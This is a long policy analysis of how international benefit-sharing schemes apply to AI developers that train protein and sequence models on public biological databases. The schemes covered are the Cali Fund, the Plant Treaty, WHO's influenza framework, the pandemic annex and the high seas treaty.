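Credit carries over fairly well to the training stage. DeepMind named the databases it used for AlphaFold 2 and the dates of its copies, which is roughly what Fort Lauderdale would have required. It could also publish a list of every record in the training set, so that depositors could see their structures had been used. Credit for individual outputs is harder. A paper on flu can name the ten laboratories whose sequences it analyses, but a prediction made from model weights doesn't come with a list of the structures that influenced it. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception because it looks up related sequences before each prediction, and its software could report which ones it found, though a model that works from a single sequence couldn't do this.

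The protected period in the Toronto statement is also easy to adapt, since a developer can leave out records less than a year old. DeepMind would have complied without trying, because the newest structures it trained on were already 16 months old when it downloaded the archive.

GISAID's duty to collaborate becomes harder to meet as the number of contributing laboratories grows. A team studying an outbreak can write to the three laboratories that sequenced the virus, but a developer training on 17 million viral genomes can't involve every originating laboratory in its research, and a mass email would hardly count as best efforts. The developer might do better to work with a few laboratories in countries that contributed a lot, or to train their staff to use the model, but this would be a new kind of duty, owed to contributors as a group.

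It is unclear whether a ban on sharing data with others would cover a model trained on that data. GISAID's influenza agreement counts "derivatives" of its data as data only if they are in its database, and model weights stored on a company's server are not in it. Publishing the weights could still amount to distributing the data if the model can reproduce sequences nearly letter for letter. If the model has learned only general patterns, the ban probably doesn't apply.

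HapMap's organisers feared patents because a patent was the obvious way to shut others out. An AI developer can do this without a patent by keeping its model's weights on its own servers, so rules against patents would not stop it. The duty to make published analyses freely available has a similar gap, because it does not apply to a company that publishes nothing. To keep access open, an agreement with AI developers would have to address secrecy directly, for instance by requiring them to release the weights after some years or to give contributors free use of the model.

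The remedy the Havasupai obtained is even harder to copy. The university could return the blood, but a developer that deleted a sequence would also have to retrain its model to be sure of removing the sequence's influence. AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days to train, so a developer could do this once, but hardly every time a community withdrew a few records. This is another reason for communities to settle the terms before anyone uploads the data.

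Enforcement would depend on the developer. A university laboratory that trains a protein model needs grants and journal papers, so funders and editors can hold it to the same norms as any other laboratory. They have little power over a company that neither applies for grants nor publishes, though the operators of a database with an access agreement could still threaten to withhold new data. GISAID's published cases suggest that this threat would have limited effect. GISAID caught people who ran public websites or shared their passwords, but a company that trained a model privately would leave little trace beyond a large download. A start-up that built on another developer's published weights would have accepted no agreement at all, like someone who found a leaked copy of HapMap's genotypes.

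## Biodiversity law and the Cali Fund

Governments have spent about a decade trying to extend benefit-sharing to companies that have no agreement with the people who supplied the data. Their main result is the Cali Fund, which asks companies to pay an amount based on their size, regardless of which genetic sequences they used. It opened in February 2025 and had collected $7,085 by October 2026.

### From permits to free sequences

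The fund belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that governments adopted in May 1992. The treaty took effect at the end of 1993 and now has 196 Parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The United States, where many AI developers are based, signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it has no duties under it.

The Convention gives each state control over access to the genetic resources in its territory. Anyone who wants a sample needs the state's prior informed consent, meaning permission from officials who know what the sample is for. They must also agree terms with the provider. Suppose a Danish detergent company wants bacteria from a hot spring in Kenya because their enzymes might work in a hot wash. The company applies for a permit and signs a contract, which might promise 1 per cent of sales from any resulting product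 and training for two Kenyan microbiologists.

Kenya would have trouble enforcing this contract once the bacteria were in a freezer in Copenhagen. Governments added the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 partly to solve that problem, and it came into force in 2014. Countries that join must make sure that users within their borders obtained their samples legally, and must appoint checkpoints, such as a research funder or patent office, to look for evidence. The protocol still relies on separate deals, so a company with samples from thirty countries may need thirty contracts.

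Free sequence databases offer a way around all of them. The Convention defines genetic material as material "containing functional units of heredity", which fits a tube of bacteria much better than a text file. If the Danish company's scientists publish the enzyme's gene in the European Nucleotide Archive (ENA), a competitor can copy the sequence, order the DNA from a synthesis firm and produce the enzyme in yeast. It doesn't ask Kenya for a permit because it never handles a Kenyan sample. Many provider countries argued that this was still a use of their genetic resources, since the Nagoya Protocol covers research on a resource's "genetic and/or biochemical composition". Countries with large biotechnology industries mostly replied that information doesn't count as material.

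The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2018) noted that "digital sequence information" (DSI) "may not be the most appropriate term", but negotiators couldn't agree on another and kept using it. In Montreal in December 2022, governments accepted that tracking every sequence was impractical and agreed on a multilateral mechanism, with one fund instead of thousands of contracts. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that their decision left DSI undefined.

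Contracts still govern physical samples. The Montreal draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2022), describes the Convention, the Nagoya Protocol and similar agreements as the legal framework for access to genetic resources. The Danish company would therefore still owe Kenya what it promised, while its competitor would deal only with the fund.

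### Who should pay

The fund's rules date from 1 November 2024, when governments meeting in Cali, Colombia, adopted Decision 16/2, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). A company should contribute if it benefits directly or indirectly from digital sequence information in its business and exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over the previous three years: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. It should pay 1 per cent of its profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue for the year. These rates are "indicative", and Third World Network noted that governments could still change them or set different rates for companies of different sizes.

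The decision lists the sectors likely to include such companies: pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information and scientific services, including AI. A company in one of these sectors owes nothing if it doesn't use DSI, so a cosmetics firm that works only with mineral pigments would be exempt. Public research and academic institutions don't have to pay either, nor do operators of public databases.

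Three invented companies show how the thresholds and rates work.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $40 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Sales | $200 million | $60 million | None |
| Profit | $10 million | A loss | None |
| Thresholds exceeded | Three | Two | One |
| Payment at 1 per cent of profit | $100,000 | Nothing | Exempt |
| Payment at 0.1 per cent of revenue | $200,000 | $60,000 | Exempt |

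The decision doesn't specify who chooses whether a company pays on profit or on revenue. If companies choose, the fund will always get the smaller amount. The two methods give the same result when profit is 10 per cent of revenue. Firm A's margin is 5 per cent, so it would choose to pay on profit, while a drug company with a 25 per cent margin would choose revenue. Firm B, which has half a billion dollars in assets, would choose profit and pay nothing.

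Firm C resembles some AI drug-discovery companies, which can raise a billion dollars to train protein models and design drugs, then go years without selling anything. The three-year average also delays payments from companies that grow fast. If a loss-making start-up has annual sales of $10 million, then $30 million, then $100 million, its average is about $47 million, so it is still exempt.

Large companies have the opposite complaint, because the rates apply to everything they earn. Alphabet had about $350 billion in revenue and $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. If the whole group counted as a user of DSI because of AlphaFold, it would owe about $350 million at the revenue rate or $1 billion at the profit rate. If only Isomorphic Labs counted, the payment would be a tiny fraction of that, perhaps zero. The decision refers to "entities" and their balance sheets but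 doesn't explain how to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries.

### Where the money goes

A United Nations office administers the fund. The money is for conserving biodiversity and using it sustainably, mainly in developing countries, and for helping those countries produce, store and analyse sequence data. At least half should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, including some in rich countries, though the decision adds "where appropriate" and makes this subject to national law.

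The Cali Fund sets aside no money for the major databases. A grant might help a laboratory in Malawi store its own sequences, but it wouldn't pay a biocurator at UniProt. The fund therefore addresses the claims of source countries and communities but does almost nothing for those of database operators. An AI developer could pay its full contribution every year and still use the Protein Data Bank (PDB) without helping to fund its upkeep.

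Governments listed three criteria for dividing the money between countries: how rich a country's biodiversity is, how much of the sequence data came from there, and how much help it needs with conservation. The second comes closest to paying countries for what they provided. But most sequences have no recorded place of collection, and governments acknowledged in the decision that such records are often incomplete, so a formula based on them would favor countries whose samples happened to be well labeled.

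The fund's steering committee has 24 members: 15 from governments, seven from Indigenous peoples and local communities, and two from UN bodies. Scientific institutions, companies and campaign groups get two observers each. The committee decides by consensus of its members, so the people who run the databases can advise on spending but can't block a decision.

### Why "should" matters

In treaty language, "shall" usually creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. Decision 16/2 uses "should" for the payments. It is also only a decision of the Convention's members, which is easier to adopt than a new treaty but doesn't bind companies, so nobody can sue Firm A for the $100,000 if it doesn't pay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, noted the decision's non-binding elements.

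Governments could change this at home. The decision invites them, whether or not they belong to the Convention, to take "administrative, policy or legislative measures" that encourage companies to pay. A country could ask for proof of payment before it awards a research grant or approves a new drug. But a government that acted alone might worry about losing investment to its neighbours, so each has some reason to wait for the others. Such measures would reach an American developer only if the United States or the countries where it sells its products adopted them.

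Companies that pay are supposed to get a certificate, and for the year it covers they should not be expected to pay more for their use of DSI under the mechanism. The certificate would be valuable if every country recognised it, but the decision leaves national laws on access and benefit-sharing unchanged and only invites countries to align them with the fund. Brazil already charges 1 per cent of net revenue from certain products based on its genetic heritage, unless an industry negotiates a lower rate. If Brazil does not recognise the certificate, a company could pay twice for the same sequence.

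The Nagoya Protocol's members didn't settle the matter either. They only took note of the decision at the resumed talks in Rome in February 2025, according to CETAF's *Outcomes of the COP16.2 in Rome*.

The certificate also has a gap that particularly affects AI developers. The mechanism covers only sequences that are public in compliance with any applicable national law and that carry no contract terms forbidding open release. A developer that has paid in full could therefore still face a claim over sequences that a laboratory uploaded in breach of its permit.

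### Which AI companies the rules cover

AI appears in the last item on the list of sectors, under services "related to digital sequence information on genetic resources", but this doesn't make every AI company a contributor. A company that trains a protein model on UniProt and sells drug candidates is clearly a user, and should pay if it is large enough. A university lab that trains the same model is exempt, but a drug company that then uses the lab's model should probably contribute, because the decision includes indirect benefits.

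A start-up that adapts an open protein model to design industrial enzymes is in the same position as the drug company, though it may be too small to owe anything. Unlike GISAID's access agreement, the Cali Fund's expectation applies to anyone who benefits, even indirectly, including people who have never visited a sequence database. Its weakness is that "indirectly" is undefined.

General-purpose chatbots show why a definition matters. A chatbot company with $20 billion in revenue would owe $20 million if it counted as a user. That seems far too much if its only use of sequence data is a few UniProt pages in its training text, but more reasonable if biotechnology firms pay it for a service that searches sequence databases and designs proteins. Most large developers fall between these cases, and the decision sets no minimum amount of use.

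The exemptions are also loosely worded. A company might publish some of its model's predictions in a free database and claim the exemption for "entities operating public databases". Governments presumably didn't mean to exempt a profitable business on those grounds, but the text doesn't rule it out.

Releasing a model for free wouldn't replace the payment. Under the decision, all users, including exempt ones, should share non-monetary benefits as appropriate, as a complement to monetary ones. A large company that gave away its model weights and trained scientists in Kenya to use them would still be expected to pay its 0.1 per cent.

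### "Databases tools and models"

Paragraph 10 of the decision's annex sets tasks for operators of "databases tools and models that are dependent on" DSI who make DSI publicly available. They should tell users about the mechanism and that those who make money from the data may have to share some of that money. They should also inform depositors of the laws on access and benefit-sharing, and ask them to confirm that nothing prohibits them from sharing the data. Operators should require depositors to give the country of origin, if known, and, when appropriate, to mention any traditional knowledge associated with the sample. All these measures must be consistent with open access.

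The checkbox that DDBJ introduced for submitters in July 2026 is one response. Governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity should make sure that the databases they fund carry out these tasks, while other governments, including the United States, which funds GenBank, are only "encouraged" to. The Convention's staff have written a preliminary guide for databases, available on the Convention's *Multilateral Mechanism and the Cali Fund* page, but it is not an official interpretation of the decision.

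The word "models" in paragraph 10 may not mean AI models. Earlier in the same decision, governments agree to explore "new tools and models, such as databases" for making DSI available, where the word clearly refers to ways of organising access. But "dependent on" DSI naturally describes a trained protein model, and the governments evidently had AI in mind when they listed the sectors.

If AI models do count, the rule would have the odd effect of placing extra duties on developers who share their work openly but not on those who keep it private. The tasks apply only to operators who make DSI publicly available. The Arc Institute, which publishes its Evo models for DNA, might qualify, especially if it also released the training sequences. A company that kept its model and data on its own servers would have no tasks under paragraph 10.

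The burden on open developers would at least be light. Most of the tasks concern depositors, which a model doesn't have. The main remaining task is to tell users about the fund, which might take two sentences on a download page. The notice could be quite useful, since a start-up that downloads an open model may never see the equivalent notice on GenBank.

### Whether protein structures count as DSI

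On the narrowest view, DSI means only DNA and RNA sequences. In 2020, an expert group working under the Convention set out wider options that added proteins, then metabolites (the small molecules that cells make), and finally associated information such as ecological data. Governments haven't chosen among these definitions.

Supporters of including protein structures can point out that a company may design a drug from a structure without needing the organism or its gene. If only DNA counted, companies could avoid paying into the fund by using protein data that somebody else derived from the DNA. Opponents can reply that a structure is further from heredity, the Convention's original subject, and that a laboratory spent months determining it. A narrow definition is also easier to apply, because once metabolites and ecological data count, it is hard to think of biological data that would be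 excluded.

Whether protein structures count as digital sequence information (DSI) would make little difference to AlphaFold 2. It also searches UniProt and MGnify, which is at least indirect use of DSI because the protein sequences there are mostly translated from DNA.

It would matter more for a program such as ProteinMPNN, from the University of Washington, which was trained on PDB structures to suggest amino acid sequences that should fold into a given shape. A company that relied on this program alone could argue that it used no DSI. A provider country might answer that crystallographers usually make their proteins from cloned genes, so the structures depend on DNA sequences. The two terms need to be defined together, because a broad enough reading of "indirect" would bring back almost everything that a narrow definition of DSI left out.

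If structures are DSI, the PDB should also ask for each sample's country of origin. Its entries name the source organism, but depositors don't normally record where it was collected. Human proteins, which make up a large part of the archive, would be outside the rules in any case because the Convention doesn't cover human genetic resources.

### Why the fund is nearly empty

The $7,085 came from three companies. Agence France-Presse reported the total when the October 2026 talks began, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). A company that barely exceeded the sales and profit thresholds would owe about $50,000 for one year, whether it paid on profit or revenue. The fund had received about a seventh of that in 20 months. The three contributors must have been small or barely profitable, or have paid less than the suggested rate.

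The fund is meant to cover its own running costs, but it can't do so yet. Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Union have helped pay to set up the mechanism.

Contributions from just a few large companies could greatly increase the fund. Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer had combined revenue of about $152 billion in 2024, so 0.1 per cent of their revenue would have been about $152 million. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes the fund as nearly empty two years after governments agreed to it, and the outlet's earlier reporting on emails revealed hesitation in industry.

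The drug industry opposed the plan from the start. IFPMA, the international federation of research-based drug companies, responded to the Cali decision by arguing that it didn't properly balance the intended benefits against the harm to science. Companies complain more specifically that the rates apply to their whole income. Johnson & Johnson also sells hip implants and surgical equipment, and it seems unfair to charge for those because another division uses gene sequences. Companies also object to the legal uncertainty, since one that pays can't be sure that Brazil or India will accept its certificate.

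Both complaints are reasonable, but they don't explain contributions this small. A company that objected to paying on hip implants could have paid 0.1 per cent of its drug sales and explained its calculation. Uncertainty about certificates justifies asking for better ones, and perhaps paying less in the meantime. A simpler explanation is that payment is optional and competitors aren't paying.

Many campaigners think the mechanism requires too little of companies and databases. Before the Cali meeting, Third World Network's *Digital Sequence Information Draft Decision Reveals Gaps & Uncertainties* (2024) called the draft unfit to deliver fair benefit-sharing. Nithin Balakrishnan, interviewed by John and Chandrashekar in *CBD COP17* (2026), linked the dispute to access to medicines and the interests of India's farmers and researchers.

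At the close of the 2026 talks, the CBD Alliance, a coalition, warned that the mechanism must not become "another route for extracting, digitising and commercialising genetic resources" from poorer countries without accountability or consent. Its statement, published by Forest & Finance as *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), also demands that provider countries and Indigenous peoples have a real say in how others generate, access and use DSI.

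This is a demand for control as well as money, so more money in the fund wouldn't satisfy it. Provider countries also have good reason to be impatient. Under the old system they could refuse a permit until a company agreed to pay, but the mechanism already lets companies use the sequences while the countries wait for the money.

### What came out of Yerevan

Decision 16/2 left two big tasks for the Convention's next conference, held in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026: setting the thresholds and rates, and agreeing on a formula for distributing the money. With two days of scheduled talks left, governments were still divided over whether the fund should start operating or wait for better rules.

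The Armenian presidency invited ministers to an informal session on 28 October, with help from the ministers of Zimbabwe and Norway. The invitation, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, lists the open questions: whether companies could choose to pay only on the products that use DSI, whether the steering committee should issue certificates straight away, and whether any money should go out before the conference approves a refined formula.

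The presidency also asked how to revise the fund's memorandum of understanding to better fit benefit-sharing. González Senosiain (2026), in *‘Where applicable’*, linked the question of who pays for genetic data, including data used by AI, to the word "donations", which implies that payment is voluntary.

The conference ended on 31 October with nearly 50 decisions, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief reports that countries approved all the major texts. The DSI terms below come from the president's draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, and the final decision may differ in its details.

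The draft reaffirms the rates of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue as indicative figures. It refers a study of rates and company sizes to a later meeting, so the thresholds stay provisional. If funded, a new working group will develop the rules further and report to the next conference, in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028. The draft also asks governments and others for their views on what "direct and indirect use" means. This is the question that affects AI companies most, and they may have to wait until 2028 for an answer.

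The draft also calls for a study of a payment based on products and services. If 30 per cent of Firm A's $200 million in sales came from products that used DSI, its revenue-based payment would fall from $200,000 to $60,000. This would answer the complaint about hip implants, but someone would have to decide which products qualify. An enzyme copied from a database record would be easy to classify, but it would be harder to classify a drug whose chemists once looked at an AlphaFold prediction and then chose a different approach, and only the company would know that this had happened. A developer that sells only access to a protein model would save nothing, since all its revenue comes from a product that uses DSI.

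The draft supports issuing certificates each year on a trial basis while the steering committee works out their exact wording and legal effect. Every contributor gets a receipt, but only users who pay in line with the rules get a certificate. The draft's cross-reference for those rules points to the wrong paragraph, one about possible new payment methods. The intended reference is presumably to the reaffirmed rates, in which case a large company couldn't buy a year's protection with a gift of $1,000. The draft also asks governments what they would need to do to recognise certificates in national law, so a certificate issued in the meantime may carry little legal weight.

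The steering committee may distribute money before the Quito conference only if the fund reaches $150 million. Half would then go to developing countries and economies in transition, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

| Share | Amount | How it would be divided |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | $15 million | Equally |
| Countries | $7.5 million | By national income per person, with more for poorer countries |
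| Countries | $52.5 million | By an index of each country's importance for biodiversity |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries and economies in transition | $67.5 million | Between countries by the same formula |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | $7.5 million | Not specified in the formula |

The formula gives no weight to where sequences came from. A country with rich forests would get the same amount whether scientists had sequenced ten of its species or ten thousand. This avoids the problem of missing labels, but providers wouldn't receive money in proportion to what they had provided. In practice, the fund would work more like conservation aid paid for by companies that use DSI.

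To reach $150 million, the fund needs about 21,000 times what it had collected by October 2026. Companies with $150 billion in combined annual revenue would raise that amount in a year if each contributed 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The committee's permission to make early payments expires when the Quito conference ends.

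## Treaties on crops, pandemic pathogens and the high seas

Several other international schemes ask companies to share what they gain from seeds, viruses or marine life. The World Health Organization's influenza framework raises the most money, $28 million a year from companies. That is almost 4,000 times what the Cali Fund collected in its first 20 months.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Does it bind companies? | Received from companies | Treatment of sequence data |
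|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant Treaty, in force since 2004 | Selling a variety bred from a treaty sample, if other breeders can't freely use it | Yes, through a contract for each sample | Very little, with about $119,000 in the first substantial payment | The contract covers seeds, and talks on data failed in 2019 |
| Influenza framework, 2011 | Using WHO's network of flu laboratories | Contracts bind vaccine makers, but the yearly payment rests on a resolution | $28 million a year | Countries share sequences, but the framework left payment for using them until later |
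| Pandemic Agreement annex, unfinished | Commercial use of pathogen samples or sequences | It would, through contracts with WHO | Nothing yet | Free access through recognised databases, with conditions for users |
| High seas treaty, in force since January 2026 | Governments haven't decided | It binds governments, which must regulate companies | Nothing yet | Public databases, with labels that show where samples came from |

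### The Plant Treaty's standard contract

A modern wheat variety can have ancestors from dozens of countries, and a breeder could hardly negotiate with all of them. Members of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) therefore pool seeds of 64 food and forage crops from their public collections. Anyone who wants a sample signs the same standard contract. *Interaction of Scientific Knowledge and Implementation of the Multilateral Environment Agreements* (Kobayashi, Domon and Watanabe, 2020) contrasts this with the Convention on Biological Diversity, which leaves the terms to national law.

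A company that prevents others from breeding from its new variety, for instance with a patent, must pay 1.1 per cent of sales after a 30 per cent deduction. That is 0.77 per cent of total sales, or $77,000 on sales of $10 million. If other breeders may use the variety freely, payment is voluntary. A similar rule for AI would charge a developer that kept its model weights secret and exempt one that published them.

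The contract also offers a flat rate of 0.5 per cent on all the company's sales of that crop for ten years, whether or not the products contain treaty material. A company with $100 million in annual wheat sales would pay $500,000 a year. If only one patented variety with $10 million in annual sales came from a treaty sample, the company would pay much less at the ordinary rate.

The first substantial payment from a seed company came in 2018, when the vegetable breeder Nunhems paid about $119,000. Most of the money in the treaty's benefit-sharing fund has come from governments. Company payments have been small partly because breeding a variety can take ten years. Companies also have their own seed collections, and payment is voluntary if competitors can breed from the new variety, which the usual form of legal protection allows.

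As with biodiversity permits, a company can avoid the contract by copying a wheat gene from a public database instead of requesting seeds. Governments tried to deal with this in a wider reform that would also have added crops and let companies subscribe to the whole system. The talks collapsed in November 2019, when several governments opposed the chair's proposal on sequence data, and resumed in 2022.

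### The influenza framework

Manufacturers have to update flu vaccines regularly because the virus keeps changing. Laboratories in WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System collect samples from patients and compare the viruses, and twice a year WHO recommends which strains vaccines should contain. The network also prepares viruses that manufacturers can grow.

Indonesia, one of the countries that feared missing out on bird flu vaccines, withheld its virus samples from the World Health Organization's flu surveillance network in 2007. Under the compromise reached in 2011, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use the network give money and vaccines in return.

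The companies together pay half the network's running costs. WHO estimated these costs at about $56.5 million for 2010, and the companies' yearly total is still half of that, roughly $28 million.

WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* explains how the organisation identifies who pays. Every year it sends a questionnaire to existing contributors, to companies and institutions that do flu research and development, and to everyone its tracking system lists as having received viruses. It then sets each manufacturer's share according to the manufacturer's "nature and capacities". The network's running costs determine how much companies pay, but the money doesn't directly subsidise those costs. WHO spends it on preparing for flu pandemics, responding to them and administering the framework.

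Manufacturers that receive the viruses also sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line or reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price. In a severe pandemic, these commitments could be worth far more than the yearly payments.

The framework is a resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, so it doesn't bind companies as a law would, yet flu companies paid. The Cali Fund has much the same weakness, so weak legal force can't fully explain why the fund is nearly empty. Flu companies probably paid because they would need the network again the following year, and because countries might have stopped sharing viruses if companies had given nothing in return. The $28 million was also modest, at less than 1 per cent of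 worldwide flu vaccine sales, which come to several billion dollars a year.

The framework deals less well with data. It asks countries to share genetic sequences, but Kobayashi and colleagues report that it postponed the question of sharing benefits from them, and that WHO's advisers were still discussing this in February 2020. A company that builds a vaccine virus from a published sequence doesn't need a sample, so it may never appear in the tracking system, although it could still receive the questionnaire.

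### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

After COVID-19, governments wanted a similar exchange for other dangerous pathogens. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) for later, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In November they were still aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

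In March, the officers running the talks proposed a complete text, the IGWG Bureau's *Draft Annex* (2026). Under it, companies that make vaccines, drugs or tests would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic, they would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production, with at least half of that share donated. They would also pay WHO an annual sum, but the draft doesn't specify the amount.

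The draft doesn't mention AI, but it would cover some AI developers. Any organisation that uses the pathogens' sequences commercially would need a contract, "including developers that do not manufacture vaccines, therapeutics or diagnostics". The negotiators were probably thinking of biotechnology firms, but the wording also fits a company that trains a model on viral genomes and sells antibody designs. Such a company would have to make a yearly payment and at least one further commitment, such as technical assistance or licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

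A university lab that trains the same model would have lighter duties, mainly to involve scientists from the laboratories that supplied the data. It would also have to tell WHO if it planned to use the sequences commercially itself. The draft doesn't address what happens if the lab publishes its weights and a start-up makes money from them. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes*, a summary of negotiators' talks in June and July, records related concerns about organisations that call themselves non-commercial while generating commercial value.

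Another clause, which could cause more trouble for model training, would require everyone in the system to use the sequences "solely for the purpose of pandemic prevention, preparedness and response". A general protein model is trained on sequences from viruses, bacteria and plants, and a customer might use it to design a detergent enzyme. Taken literally, the clause would require the developer to leave the system's sequences out of the training set, even though a broader model might also be better at designing vaccines.

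The draft defines sequence information as "genomic information", so it probably would not cover a protein structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Databases that WHO recognises would have to provide the sequences free of charge and keep a permanent identifier and the country of origin with each one. They would also have to tell users that using the data commits them to signing a contract or accepting terms. A user who broke the terms could lose access.

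The terms users would have to accept before downloading anything are less clear. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026) reports that by July negotiators were open to click-through agreements but disagreed on whether these should include benefit-sharing. They also disagreed on registration, which some delegations wanted for accountability and others saw as a barrier to research. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* reports a separate objection, that anonymous access could help someone recreate or design a dangerous virus.

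Buder compares rival proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union. The Africa Group's would keep raw data under the control of the countries that supplied it, while the EU's would build on existing databases. They also differ on whether users could download raw data. If users couldn't, a developer would have to train its model inside the countries' own systems or do without the data, and a user who withdrew would no longer have a complete copy.

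Poorer countries don't want to promise to share pathogens while companies can choose whether to take part. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) argues that the agreement rules this out because it puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits on an equal footing. After the September round, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported growing consensus on attaching identifiers to samples and sequences, but none on whether countries would be legally obliged to share them.

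James Love of Knowledge Ecology International doubts that access to pathogens gives WHO enough leverage. COVID-19 spread so widely that companies could easily get samples without WHO. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, adds that AI makes it harder to prove that a company used a particular sequence, because a model learns patterns from millions of sequences at once. He wants governments to require manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before registering or selling a pandemic product, whether or not they used the system's data.

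This would be easier to enforce, since a company can find another source of virus samples but can't replace the German or Brazilian market. But it would affect AI developers only indirectly. A developer that licensed a protein model to a vaccine maker would sell no pandemic product itself, so it would pay nothing unless the vaccine maker passed on some of the cost.

### The high seas treaty

The high seas treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ) took effect on 17 January 2026. It covers waters that belong to no country, and no member may claim sovereignty over the marine genetic resources there. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that membership reached 100 on 23 September.

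The treaty expressly includes digital sequence information (DSI). Researchers must give notice before they collect samples, and the United Nations' *BBNJ Agreement* website has a section for information about marine genetic resources. Each batch gets an identifier. Once someone starts using the samples or sequences, their government must make sure that these go into public repositories within three years. The identifier should help people recognise sequences from the high seas, but probably not after a modeller has mixed them with billions of others.

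Databases may attach reasonable conditions to access, including payment of the costs of maintaining the collection and providing the data. This could allow a database to charge an AI developer for upkeep, whereas the pandemic draft requires free access. GenBank and its partners have promised not to charge, so they would have to change their policies before doing so.

Members haven't yet had a chance to decide what companies should pay. Their first conference is in January 2027, according to High Seas Alliance's *CBD COP-17 Briefings* (2026). The treaty's options include payments when a product reaches certain milestones, a percentage of sales, and a periodic fee based on a country's overall activity. In the meantime, each developed country is to pay into a special fund an amount equal to half its share of the treaty's budget.

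The treaty also applies to the use of older samples and sequences, unless a country opts out when it joins. A developer in a member country could therefore have duties for a seawater sample from 2010. AlphaFold 2's largest sequence collection included marine catalogues, but a database record alone may not show whether a sample came from the high seas or a country's coastal waters.

### Could scientific databases copy the influenza scheme?

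Relatively few companies make flu products, and WHO can contact them all. The companies need new viruses and strain recommendations every year, and they know the total cost they have to share. The Plant Treaty had stronger contracts, but companies could often avoid owing anything by breeding from other seeds. Companies with access to open sequence databases don't even have to look for another source. These comparisons suggest that a continuing need for the service matters more than a binding contract, although one successful scheme can't show which condition mattered most.

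Having a known cost is the easiest condition for a scientific database to meet. Half the 2023 budget of the PDB's US data centre is $3.75 million, which would average $187,500 each if 20 developers shared it. If all the world's biological databases cost $60 million a year, half would be $30 million, about what flu companies already pay.

The number of payers is harder to settle. Few companies are likely to train large biological models from scratch, and one organisation could probably identify most of them. But many more can build on published weights, and a fair scheme might have to include drug companies too. WHO can start with a list of laboratories and companies that received viruses, whereas the PDB has no similar list because anyone can download its files anonymously.

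AI developers also need databases less regularly than flu companies need WHO. A vaccine for last year's strain may work poorly, but a protein model trained on last year's structures is still useful. Developers need access more often when a model looks up records to answer questions, or when a company sells predictions that rely on newly discovered sequences. Even then, the company can usually keep its own copy of the database and update it for free.

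To copy the flu scheme, a database's operators would therefore have to offer something that developers needed repeatedly, such as early access to new data, a reliable high-speed connection or help with preparing training sets. Developers might pay for that, but the payment would be closer to a service fee than to benefit-sharing for data they already had.

KEI (2026) warned the pandemic negotiators in April against relying too heavily on the influenza framework as a model. KEI would attach obligations to patents or product registration, where companies have less room to avoid them. The warning is reasonable for scientific databases too, because the flu scheme was built around samples that WHO's laboratories control, while public databases have already been widely copied.

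### One dataset under several treaties

A developer's training data may include sequences covered by each of these agreements. In *Harmonize rules for digital sequence information benefit-sharing across UN frameworks*, Sett, Kress and colleagues (2024) sorted the records in GenBank and its partner archives as if every country had joined every treaty. They found that 56 per cent would come under the Convention on Biological Diversity, 10 per cent under the Plant Treaty, 3 per cent under pandemic rules and less than 1 per cent under the high seas treaty. Most of the rest were artificial sequences or came from patents, model organisms or humans.

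Even a narrow project can combine these categories. In 2018, scientists described an enzyme from a bacterium in Antarctic sea ice. The enzyme digests starch and might be useful in cold-water detergents. They compared it with 27 related enzymes in public databases, which recorded no country of origin for any of them. The project could fall under the high seas treaty because the bacterium came from sea ice, and some of the other enzymes probably came from countries with their own rules under the biodiversity convention.

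Sequences from different sources become harder to separate when a company uses them to design new ones. Moderna's February 2020 patent application for a coronavirus vaccine drew on 176 public sequences from respiratory viruses and disclosed 96 new ones, many of them labelled artificial. Sett and colleagues report that the RNA in Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is only about 70 per cent identical to any natural SARS-CoV-2 sequence in the archives. They warn that separate benefit-sharing schemes could encourage companies to create sequences, including with AI, that nobody can trace to a country or treaty.

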